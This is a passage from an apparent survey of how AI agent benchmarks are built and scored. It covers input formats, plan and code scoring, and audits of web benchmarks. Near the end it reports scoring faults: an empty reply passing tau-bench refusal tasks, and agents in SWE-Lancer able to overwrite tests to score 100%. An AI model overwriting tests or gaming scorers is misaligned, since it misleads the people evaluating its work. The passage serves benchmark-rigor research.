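An accessibility tree is a text listing of interface elements that programs provide for tools such as screen readers. It gives a dialog button's exact position but may contain little about the photograph behind the dialog, so an agent asked to brighten the darkest part of the photograph needs the pixels. Set-of-Mark adds numbered boxes around interface elements, which let the agent pick a number instead of estimating coordinates, but the numbers can't specify a point inside a box. The boxes can be drawn from an accessibility tree, but *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) also draws them with software that detects elements in the pixels.

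OSWorld's original scores are outdated, but they are still useful for comparing the four conditions. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Both | Numbered screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (GPT-4 for the tree alone) | 12.2% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4% | 5.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 2.4% | 4.4% | 6.7% |

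The two OpenAI models did about twice as well with an accessibility tree as with a screenshot alone, and adding the screenshot to the tree didn't improve their results. The researchers examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had written a sensible plan. This suggests that the agents had trouble locating things on the screen, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o still failed 89% of the tasks when the tree gave it every position. Numbered boxes didn't help GPT-4o either. The researchers suspect that the boxes clutter screens with many elements, such as spreadsheets.

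Screenshots alone are less of a handicap than they were. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 300 longer tasks across six platforms, using only screenshots. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 68.5%, GPT-6 Astra 66.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.6%, compared with 77.3% for people. On the Linux tasks, all three models did better than people. The paper reports no runs with a tree, so its results don't show how much one would add. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests administrative work in healthcare, agents generally did better with a tree than with screenshots, although one is often unavailable in real deployments.

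These choices make scores from different benchmarks hard to compare. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a set of data-science tasks, gives agents both a screenshot and a tree in its main experiments. Shen and colleagues recommend reporting scores for each kind of input separately, and using numbered screenshots to test whether an agent failed to locate its target or failed to plan.

### Crafting from text and from pictures

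*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) makes a more controlled comparison, using the crafting screen from the game Minecraft. To make a green bed, for example, an agent has to smelt a cactus into dye, put the dye and a white bed in the crafting grid, and take out the result. Both the text and the picture show every item, its quantity and its slot, and each action has only one possible result. The table gives the share of solvable tasks that models from 2024 and 2025 completed without looking up recipes.

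| Model | Text | Picture converted to text by a detector | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 13% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | not tested | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7% | not tested | 0% |

The detector is a separate neural network that lists the items it finds in the picture. It identified an item's type and quantity correctly 86% of the time, so a list of ten items would be entirely right only about 22% of the time if errors were independent. This condition allows a rough division of the failures. If $T$, $D$ and $I$ are the success rates with text, detector output and pictures, then

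$$1 - I = (1 - T) + (T - D) + (D - I).$$

GPT-4o mini failed 98% of the tasks when given images and 93% when given perfect text. The detector's mistakes added three percentage points to the failure rate, and replacing the detector with the model's own vision added two more. Perception therefore accounted for a small share of the failures, even though the success rate fell by more than two-thirds, from 7% to 2%. Both increases are uncertain because three points correspond to only about three of the 97 solvable tasks.

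The first term isn't all planning, either. When Dagan and colleagues let Llama 70B look up recipes, its score with text rose from 26% to 67%, so many of its earlier failures came from not knowing the recipes. (The 26% is higher than in the table because the model could also write down its reasoning.)

In the picture condition, an attempt can involve up to 30 pictures, and a model that reads one picture well may still lose track over a long series. The text includes the code for each slot that the agent has to use in its answer, such as A1, but with a picture the agent must work out the code from the item's position. Dagan and colleagues suggest that a model may perceive that an item is at the "bottom left" but fail to name the slot.

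The model being tested can also convert images to text itself, in place of a separate detector. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) turned written problems into images, and every model did worse on the images than on the original text. As a control, each model first transcribed the image and then reasoned from its transcription. If a model solves a problem this way but fails when working directly from the image, it can read the content but doesn't reason as well from pixels.

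### When the text and the picture differ in other ways

The difference between text and image scores separates seeing from planning only if the text and images carry the same information. A description that names an object, such as a pan, already breaks this condition. Text can also leave out distractions. An unfiltered accessibility tree can reveal items that aren't visible on the screen, in which case part of the gap comes from state that the screenshot doesn't show.

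Text can also be harder to use than a picture. In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 500 puzzles that require drawing a path through a grid under various rules. Qwen 3.5 397B solved 14.4% from the original pictures and 38.0% from text. It solved 48.4% from pictures with coordinates printed in the cells and words in place of the symbols, so the text score is too low an estimate of how the model would do if it saw perfectly. A likely reason is that the labelled picture preserves the two-dimensional layout, which the text version turns into a sequence of lines.

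The labels also changed the kinds of errors the models made. With the original pictures, 11.8% of paths, averaged over all the models, joined the correct start and exit, compared with about 90% when the cells contained coordinates. Many apparent planning errors must therefore have begun with a misread picture. The researchers acknowledge that the labels were designed for this puzzle, so the result doesn't show that similar labels would help with photographs or ordinary screens.

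*DualWorldBench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave six newer models delivery tasks in simulated buildings and on a campus. The text lists the coordinates of each pickup and delivery but not the walls. The picture is a map seen from above with the locations marked. In the table, a plan is valid if it breaks no rules, such as the robot's carrying limit. Route length is relative to the shortest route for the parcels the agent delivered.

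| Model | Valid plans: text / map / both | Route length: text / map / both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% / 99% / 98% | 1.13 / 1.39 / 1.13 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 100% / 98% / 100% | 1.26 / 1.54 / 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% / 56% / 52% | 1.38 / 1.45 / 1.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% / 18% / 76% | 1.93 / 3.19 / 2.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% / 13% / 64% | 1.78 / 2.03 / 1.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% / 84% / 99% | 1.46 / 1.90 / 1.90 |

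GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7 Plus almost always wrote valid plans in every condition, while GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so far less often when they had only the map. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models remain reliable with images. Claude Opus 5 is an exception, but 30% of its plans broke a rule even with text, so reading images is not its main problem.

Route lengths are harder to interpret because the map and the coordinates each leave out some information. An ideal planner should find shorter routes with the map, which shows where the walls are. But GPT-5.6 Sol's routes were 39% longer than necessary with the map and only 13% longer with coordinates. The model may have judged distances poorly from the map, or the walls may rarely have changed the best order of deliveries.

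*DualWorldBench* attributes most invalid plans to ordering errors and few to misread locations. Yet GPT-5.4 mini almost never broke a rule when given text. A model that confuses two markers on a map may try to deliver a parcel it hasn't picked up, and an analysis of the finished plan would count this as an ordering error. Comparing a model's results on text and images is therefore a better way to find the cause of its errors than classifying the errors it makes with one type of input.

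### Whether the images are necessary

The "multimodal" label covers tasks that require images, tasks where images are optional, and tasks where a text description could replace them. As with recorded tasks, a simple test is to remove the images, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how much the score falls.

*EmbodiedBench* (2025) compared text with images using two OpenAI models from 2024. The benchmark has four simulated environments. The first three listed below have 300 tasks each, and the last has 228.

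| Environment | GPT-4o, with / without images | GPT-4o mini, with / without images |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (EB-ALFRED) | 56.3% / 58.0% | 24.0% / 31.3% |
| Household rearrangement (EB-Habitat) | 59.0% / 56.0% | 32.7% / 36.7% |
| Navigation | 57.7% / 17.4% | 32.8% / 8.3% |
| Robot arm | 28.9% / 16.2% | 4.8% / 6.6% |

All four environments count as multimodal, but only navigation depended heavily on images for both models. There, the agent moves and turns in small steps, and only the camera shows where the target is. Without images, GPT-4o's score on the longest navigation tasks fell from 55% to zero. In EB-ALFRED, the agent can use commands such as "find an apple", and it gets text feedback on why an action failed. On a subset of 50 tasks, removing that feedback lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points, while removing the images lowered it by only two.

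Even tasks designed to require vision may not need it. EmbodiedBench has a set of household tasks that identify objects by features such as colour or shape. Without images, GPT-4o's score on these rose from 46% to 52% in EB-ALFRED and from 68% to 74% in EB-Habitat. Each rise is only three tasks and could be chance, but neither score fell, as would be expected if the tasks required vision. The model may have guessed the object from the list of available actions.

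The result also depends on the harness. The robot arm's harness supplies object positions as text, as Wang and colleagues did in their tabletop experiment. This probably explains how GPT-4o could complete 16.2% of the robot-arm tasks without images. If the harness hadn't supplied this text, removing the images would presumably have lowered the score more.

A small loss can also mean that the model can't use the images. GPT-4o mini completed about 5% of the robot-arm tasks with or without them, so its scores don't show whether the tasks require sight. The test is more informative with a model that does well when it has the images. *DualWorldBench* allows a similar test of newer models, comparing text plus a map with text alone. Removing the map didn't make any model's routes longer, but it reduced the share of parcels that Qwen3-VL-8B delivered from 97% to 54%. The map still contains useful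 information, because GPT-5.6 Sol's routes were 13% longer than the shortest ones, and a planner that read the walls perfectly would have closed that gap.

Adding images to a complete text description is a different experiment from replacing the text with images. In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested models on games with a written description of each scene, then added a picture of the current scene. GPT-4o's average progress fell from 32.3% to 22.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 32.6% to 35.5%. An ideal player could ignore an unhelpful picture, so GPT-4o's drop suggests that the picture distracted it. The experiment doesn't show how well either model could play from pictures alone.

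The two averages also cover different games, because the second leaves out TextWorld, which has no pictures. This matters most for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose average rose from 21.0% without pictures to 25.8% with them. It had scored zero on TextWorld because Google's safety filter blocked the game. If all six games had equal weight, its average on the other five was about 25.2% without pictures, so the improvement on the same games was only about 0.6 percentage points.

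To test whether text can replace the images, researchers have to remove them and supply a description instead. If the score falls after removal but recovers with the description, the task needs the information in the images but not the images themselves. *OS-Omni* already has a mode with only the accessibility tree, so researchers could run this comparison with current models on the platforms where the trees are complete enough.

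## How single actions, whole plans and code are scored

The output label records whether an agent returns a single action, a plan or code, but not how the benchmark checks it. Cao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of success rate. Response-based success compares the agent's final text with a standard answer, action-based success compares its actions with an expert's, and state-based success checks the state of the environment. WebArena uses response-based and state-based success. When the task is to answer a question, the scorer checks for an exact match, required phrases or the same meaning. When the task is to change something on a website, a program inspects the site's database and pages.

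Each kind of scoring can give credit to an agent that did something wrong. A check of the final answer can pass an agent that answered from memory without opening the website. A comparison with an expert's steps can give credit for 19 of 20 steps when the agent got the one that matters wrong. If an agent orders the pan that the user wanted and then orders another, a state check that looks only for the first pan won't detect the mistake.

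### Single actions

The easiest way to check an action is to compare it with a reference without executing it. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) scored calls to software tools this way on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. An answer passed if its function names and arguments matched the reference, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Because no real service received the calls, a pass shows that the model translated a request into the expected calls, but not that it could use a real service's response.

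A benchmark can run the agent's actions and check the resulting state without a reference action, so this method works when a step has several valid actions. But the check usually comes at the end of the task, so a failed check doesn't show which action caused the failure. Some benchmarks add checks along the way. TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, gives partial credit for each intermediate checkpoint the agent reaches.

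Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, tried to learn more from the steps taken during a task. They completed 794 of WebArena's 812 tasks by hand and recorded every step. They then compared these steps with those of two agents running GPT-4o mini, an older model, and used a language model to judge which agent steps matched the human ones. One agent chose each action based on the current page. The other first wrote a plan for the whole task and kept it in the prompt while choosing its actions.

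| Metric | What it measures | Step-by-step agent | Agent with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step success | share of the person's steps that the agent also took | 82% | 58% |
| Recovery | share of departures from the person's route after which the agent returned to it | 36% | 31% |
| Repetitiveness | share of actions that did not repeat the previous one | 79% | 81% |
| Element accuracy | share of steps at which the agent did what it had just announced | 82% | 90% |
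| Partial success | share of required items in the final answer, for tasks with several | 22% | 12% |

The step-by-step agent followed people more closely than the agent with a plan, taking about four-fifths of the steps a person would take, but it completed few tasks. Shahnovsky and Dror report overall success rates of 38.41% for the step-by-step agent and 36.29% for the one with a plan, yet neither exceeded 13% on any of the five groups of websites. The overall rates are close to the sums of the five group rates (39.4 and 38.3), so the true averages are probably nearer 8%.

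Step success can be this high because it ignores extra actions. People needed about eight steps per task on average, while the agents took 15 and 20, which gave them more chances to match. In the paper's example, a person looking for smartphones clicks "Products", then "Electronics", then a filter for smartphones. The agent makes the same three clicks among others, then clicks "Back". Its step success is 100%, although the last click presumably takes it away from the page the user asked for.

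The metric can also be too low. In the tasks it completed, the agent with a plan matched only 63% of the person's steps, so it must often have found another way. Shahnovsky and Dror also note that the recovery rates are close to the overall success rates, and infer that an agent that finds its way back tends to finish. The two rates are not close if the success rate was nearer 8%.

Trajectory metrics are more useful than final-state checks for finding out why an agent failed. Element accuracy revealed cases in which an agent correctly decided to scroll down but wrote the command in the wrong format, so nothing happened. A final-state check would not distinguish this agent from one that could not identify the right action.

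### One plan, four scores

Scoring a whole plan also requires dealing with the order of its steps. Suppose a plan for a sandwich has four steps: take out two slices of bread, butter one, put jam on the other, and press them together. The butter and the jam can go on in either order, but the reference plan lists the butter first. As a graph, the reference plan has four links, which run from taking out the bread to each spreading step and from each spreading step to pressing the slices together. In the formal version of the task, the last action is possible only when one slice has butter and the other has jam.

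Exact match requires the same steps in the same order. The longest common subsequence is the longest list of steps that occurs in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed. Graph matching finds the largest set of steps for which the two graphs agree about every direct link. With $m$ matching steps, $n_p$ steps in the submitted plan and $n_r$ in the reference, the last two methods can both use the score

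$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_p + n_r}.$$

Simulation needs no reference plan. It carries out each action in turn and checks whether the result is a sandwich with both spreads.

| Submitted plan | Exact match | Longest common subsequence | Graph match | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butter, then jam, as a strict sequence | pass | 1.00 | 0.50 | valid |
| Jam, then butter, marked as independent | fail | 0.75 | 1.00 | valid |
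| Butter only, with the jam step missing | fail | 0.86 | 0.86 | invalid |

Only simulation separates the two plans that make the sandwich from the one that doesn't. The longest common subsequence scores the broken plan above the valid plan that starts with jam. Graph matching scores the broken plan above the strict sequence, which loses half its marks because it adds a link from butter to jam and omits two direct links in the reference, from bread to jam and from butter to the final step.

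Other benchmarks compare plans as text. According to Cao and colleagues, ISG-Bench uses BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. Unlike exact match, BERTScore tolerates different wording. But it may miss an error that makes a plan invalid, because sentences such as "put jam on the buttered slice" and "put jam on the other slice" are very similar even when only one of them belongs in a valid plan.

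### Graphs of steps

*Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WorFBench, which scores both the order of steps and the graph of their dependencies. Its 2,146 test tasks include tool calls, household chores and everyday instructions. The scorer first converts each step into numbers that represent its meaning, then pairs steps whose similarity is at least 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. To score the order, it tries up to 20 arrangements that the reference graph allows and keeps the best match, so the sandwich plan that starts with jam would get full marks. To score the graph, it applies the rule in the example above but also adds markers for the start and end of the plan.

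GPT-4 scored 67.32 for order and 52.47 for graphs, and the other models in the study showed gaps of similar size. Qiao and colleagues conclude that planning a graph is harder than planning a sequence. But part of the gap comes from the scoring, because leaving out one step can lower the graph score three times as much as the order score. If the reference has three steps in a row and a model leaves out the middle one, the order score is 0.8. The model's graph now links the first step directly to the third, which the reference does not, so only one step can match and the graph score is 0.4.

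Models also seem to find dependencies difficult. When Qiao and colleagues supplied the correct steps and asked only for the links between them, scores improved but remained unsatisfactory. Missing dependencies don't always make a plan wrong, though. A strict sequence still makes the sandwich, but two cooks can't work on it at once. On one set of tool tasks, running independent steps in parallel shortened the average completion time by a fifth to a third.

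A reference-based score also rewards a model for dividing a task in the same way as the reference. GPT-4 was given the correct trajectories when it wrote the WorFBench references, and filters and people then removed faulty references. Training on such references raised the graph score of Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, from 43.7 to 70.4 on similar tasks, well above GPT-4's score. On database tasks unlike those in its training, its score rose only from 39.7 to 48.7, below GPT-4's 54.4. Much of what it learned was probably the style of the references, but its plans were also useful. GPT-4 completed 47.0% of ALFWorld tasks in one test set when given the trained model's plans, compared with 28.4% without them.

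TaskBench, which also asks for workflows made of tool calls, reports one F1 score for the steps (the chosen tools), another for the links between them, and two more for the names and values of the tools' settings. By this method, the strict sandwich sequence would score 1.00 for its steps and 0.57 for its links, which shows that the disagreement is in the links but not whether the plan works.

### Plans that a simulator can check

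PlanBench uses small puzzles with exact rules, so a validator can simulate any plan. The validator accepts every valid plan, including ones nobody anticipated, and can report the exact step where an invalid plan fails.

Simulation accepts a plan with many pointless steps unless the benchmark also scores length, and it can't detect problems involving anything missing from the formal description. If the description of a kitchen doesn't include the hob, for example, a plan that leaves the gas on is valid. Simulation also gives no credit for a plan that is nearly right, and it requires someone to write the formal description.

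A valid plan also doesn't show how the model found it. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the predicates in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, without changing the possible moves or the best plans. One model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40.0% when every predicate was renamed. The model always attempted an answer, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible. The test therefore partly measured how well the model could use the meaning of familiar words.

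*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averages 97% on four sets of PlanBench tasks. Debnath and colleagues' description of language models as unreliable planners is therefore out of date, as is the finding they cite that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard problems. PlanBench is too easy to separate the best models, since its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

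*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) presents a much harder test, with 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Its Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan. The competing planning programs had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. A second version of the tasks replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a planning program.

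| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the winners of two of the competition's tracks, and some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. Its lead of 11 tasks depends on the choice of domains, however. Gemini solved all 45 Spanner tasks, against Scorpion Maidu's 30, but only 16 Rovers tasks, against 31. The models also used far more computing power. Even so, the conclusion that language models can't produce valid plans without help no longer holds.

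Memory of well-known puzzles doesn't explain the result either. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, even with random names. Compared with the normal names, it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it didn't recognise. If its success depended on recognising the puzzle, it should have lost many more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise.

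### Code, tests and final states

Benchmarks that require code usually score it by running it. HumanEval tests whether a short function returns the right results, and SWE-bench tests whether a change to a repository fixes the bug. Unit tests accept any program that behaves correctly, so they work even when a task has several valid answers, but they check only the cases their writers included.

Running tests also requires precautions that comparing text does not. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) added the hidden tests to each SWE-bench repository only after the agent had stopped. They deleted the repository's history before the agent started, because the agent could have looked up the official repair there. They also undid any changes to the test files and confirmed that the tests could still be found, since a run with no tests could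 count as a pass.

Agents can also act on a simulated world by writing code. In AppWorld, the agent writes programs that operate everyday apps, and its score is the share of tasks whose goals it has achieved. A check of this kind inspects what the apps contain afterwards. If the task is to pay a friend back for dinner, the quality of the code doesn't matter as long as the right payment appears in the app. A good check must also catch changes the user did not ask for, such as a second payment.

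### Plans completed by a solver

In some systems, the language model writes a formal description of the problem and another program searches for a plan. In LLM+P, which Cao and colleagues describe, the model translates a description in ordinary language into the formal notation PDDL, a conventional planner finds a plan, and the model translates that plan back into ordinary language. The final output is a plan, but the model's part in finding it is to specify the problem's objects, facts and goals.

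Researchers have divided the work in several ways.

| Method | What the language model does | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | writes the whole plan | checks the result |
| LLM-Modulo | proposes plans and revises rejected ones | checks each proposal |
| LLM+P | describes the problem in PDDL | finds the plan |
| LeanPlan | writes code that guides the search | finds the plan |

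A translation error can produce a valid plan for the wrong problem. If the model omits jam from the goal, the solver will return a correct plan for a butter sandwich. A validator that uses the model's description will accept this plan, so the benchmark needs a description that the model did not write. The Planetarium benchmark measures the quality of such translations directly.

Leaving the search to a solver helps some models much more than others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6% on PlanBench on its own and 91.6% with a PDDL-based system. For Gemini 3 Flash, the difference was 0.1 points. Gemini could evidently do the search in these small puzzles itself, so a high score with a solver is weak evidence that a model needed one.

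In *LeanPlan* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic, which is code that estimates how far a state is from the goal, and a solver uses it to search for the shortest plan. The search reliably finds the shortest plan only if the estimate is never too high, and a computer-checked proof establishes this for each of 13 domains. With these heuristics, the system solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. On 270 tasks from three domains that had never been public, it solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. The solver planned each task, using general knowledge the model had found about the domain to plan faster.

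### The same task in different forms

Tool calls allow a direct comparison between output forms, because an agent can either request one call at a time in JSON or write a script that makes several. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) introduced the scripting approach for general agents as CodeAct. On tasks that combine several tools, CodeAct achieved up to 20% higher success than the alternatives, with 30% fewer turns. The models in that study are now obsolete, but newer comparisons have mostly had similar results.

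Patel and colleagues compared scripts with JSON using 14 models released between late 2024 and mid-2026. Eleven models scored at least as high with scripts as with JSON, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with scripts. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, and two other OpenAI models fell almost as far. These three models' scripts crashed because they often wrote the code for a line break as ordinary characters, so their lower scores reflect a formatting fault rather than an inability to choose the right calls.

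The way Patel and colleagues checked answers also limits what their results show about planning. The functions in a script only returned the arguments they received, so when one call depended on another's result, the model had to work out that result from its own knowledge. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 80.8% to 96.2% on these tasks when it wrote scripts, but no model could know in advance the prices that a real flight search returns.

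*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) ran the calls in a simulated company with 42 tools for jobs such as billing and support, and checked the final state. Each model attempted the same 119 tasks under several arrangements. In the first two, the model either saw every tool's description or searched for tools itself. In the last two, a smaller model selected a few tools for it.

| Model | JSON, all tools shown | Scripts, tools found by search | JSON, tools preselected | Scripts, tools preselected |
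|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 82.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 86.6% | 93.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 67.2% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison because both use the same method of finding tools. Scripts did better for all three models there, too. However, the 119 tasks come from only 21 templates. When Rai accounted for this, the advantage of scripts on a combined measure of success and cost remained significant only for Qwen.

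For two of the three models, scripts did better than JSON calls only when Rai's tool descriptions included the structure of the results, such as whether a tool returns a list. Without this information, Gemma's success with scripts fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron's from 55.5% to 16.0%, both below their scores with JSON. Qwen still succeeded on 97.5% of tasks, well above its 85.7% with JSON. A model that makes one JSON call at a time sees each result before it writes the next call, while a model that writes a script has to decide how to use results it hasn't seen, although it could run up to three scripts per task. Changing the output form therefore also changed the loop, and a difference in scores reflects both.

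Code can help even when only one step remains. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, a 2025 study, gave 15 models a tool's reply and a question about it. Thirteen were more accurate when they wrote a program to extract the answer than when they answered directly. Of the three scoring methods, exact match was the strictest and a language-model judge was the most lenient, so part of code's advantage may be that programs return answers in a more consistent format.

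### Many actions, one graded program

Cao and colleagues list the output of SWE-bench as code in their tables. This described the original test well, because the model wrote its correction in one answer. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* that later systems added a terminal through which an agent can search and edit files. The agent now returns a series of actions, as in a web benchmark, but the tests still check only the final program.

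Experiments by Yang, Yu and Desell show how much activity this leaves out. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same 100 SWE-bench tasks with different sets of tools. With their normal tools, Claude Code made about 28 tool calls per task and Codex about 23. With only a tool for running scripts, Claude Code made about 30 and Codex about 17. The share of tasks solved changed by less than two percentage points for either agent, while the cost fell by about 20% for Codex.

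The final test results therefore barely reflected a change that altered nearly every action the agents took. Scoring by final tests suits a user who only wants working software, but it makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of planning. An agent can fail because it searched the wrong files, misunderstood the fault or made a typo in the right repair. HumanEval has the same output label, although models tested on it have no files to search.

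## Audits of changing websites and faulty scoring

The five labels don't show whether a benchmark's tasks are possible or its scorer is right. WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites such as Amazon and Google Flights, is interactive, partially observable and closed-loop. By early 2025, developers were reporting that their agents completed almost 90% of its tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on a wider range of live websites in *An Illusion of Progress?*, and most of the agents failed about 70% of the tasks.

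### Lower scores on more websites

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Its developers checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, whose recordings date from 2023, and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated reference routes. They kept 167 Mind2Web tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. They left out websites with strong protection against bots, so the test omits one obstacle that agents meet in practice.

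Each attempt began on the relevant website, and the agent had instructions not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt. The table compares their verdicts with those of WebJudge, an automatic judge built on a language model.

| Agent | Success according to people | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
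| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

On WebVoyager, the agents' own developers had reported scores of 89% for Browser Use, 87% for Operator and 73% for Agent-E. SeeAct, from early 2024, did about as well as three of the later agents. These scores date from April 2025, so they show how much the two tests differed rather than what current agents can do.

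Part of the difference comes from shortcuts. Xue and colleagues built an agent that only typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks but 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web, mostly those that take a person five steps or fewer. WebVoyager's automatic judge also passed runs too easily. It used the agent's final answer along with the screenshots, and these answers often reported actions the agent had not taken or information it had not found.

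WebJudge lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and judges the attempt from those and the list of actions, ignoring the final answer. With o4-mini, it agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts, and its success rates differed from theirs by 3.8 percentage points on average. That difference is small partly because opposite errors cancel. For Operator, the published rates imply that WebJudge rejected about 29 attempts that people had accepted and accepted about 20 that they had rejected.

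Agreement was lower on unfamiliar websites. In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran agents from 2025 and earlier on tasks from 800 websites. WebJudge agreed with people on 71% to 81% of attempts, depending on which model it used. People rejected most attempts, so a judge that rejected every one would have agreed with them 70% to 78% of the time. The researchers' own judge, NavEval, reached 91%. It also reads the requests that the browser sends to the website, which can show, for example, whether the agent applied a price filter that is hard to see in a screenshot.

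### One benchmark, many procedures

Developers had also tested their agents on WebVoyager in different ways. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 published evaluations and checked all 643 tasks by hand. Most of the evaluations did not report the country in which the agent ran, although websites change their layout by region and European visitors often have to dismiss a cookie banner. Three counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, and the other eight did not specify how they treated one.

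More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that had since passed. Developers moved these dates into the future by different amounts, which changes the difficulty when an agent has to click through a calendar month by month. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for example by accepting a recipe with 4.5 stars where the original task asked for five.

Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Counting all 55 as failures would have lowered the agent's score from 89% to about 81%. The developers also had people review only the attempts that their automatic judge had marked as failed or uncertain, so the review could raise the score but not lower it.

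Akkil and colleagues' corrected version has 535 tasks. Each task names the website, and finishing on another site counts as a failure. A script sets the dates a fixed number of days ahead. People may step in only to solve CAPTCHAs, and the agent may retry only after an external fault such as an outage. Two reviewers judge each attempt against written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time.

Operator completed 68.6% of these tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported. The stricter procedure does not account for the whole drop, because the researchers had also replaced some easy tasks with harder ones. The new tasks probably do not account for all of it either. About 15% of the original tasks were easy, and about 10% of the new set needs deeper reasoning or longer navigation. Even if Operator had passed every easy task and failed every demanding one, the change would have lowered its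 score only to about 76%. The remaining difference could come from the rules, the reviewers, changes to the websites or the unknown number of tasks that OpenAI had excluded.

Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes the competing Agent-E. Because they tested only Operator, their result shows that the procedure can change a score substantially, but not whether it changes how agents rank.

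### Passing by doing nothing

Faulty scoring also affects benchmarks whose environments never change. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist with two main requirements. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity requires that the scorer reports a pass if and only if the agent has completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven failed the first requirement and seven failed the second.

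A well-known case of faulty scoring is τ-bench, the 2024 predecessor of τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the scorer checks that the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns an empty reply also passes this check. Such requests make up 38% of the 50 airline tasks, so the empty agent scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent running GPT-4o.

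Several later models also scored below this baseline. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 completed 30% of the airline tasks and DeepSeek R1 completed 10%. These models are not necessarily worse at customer service than the empty agent, which never answers and so fails every customer who has a valid request. A score of 38% could come from an agent that handles some requests of every kind or from one that handles none.

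The checklist exposed other faults:

- In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work.
- In WebArena, the scorer accepted an empty reply to some impossible tasks and ignored irrelevant text around a correct answer, which raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.
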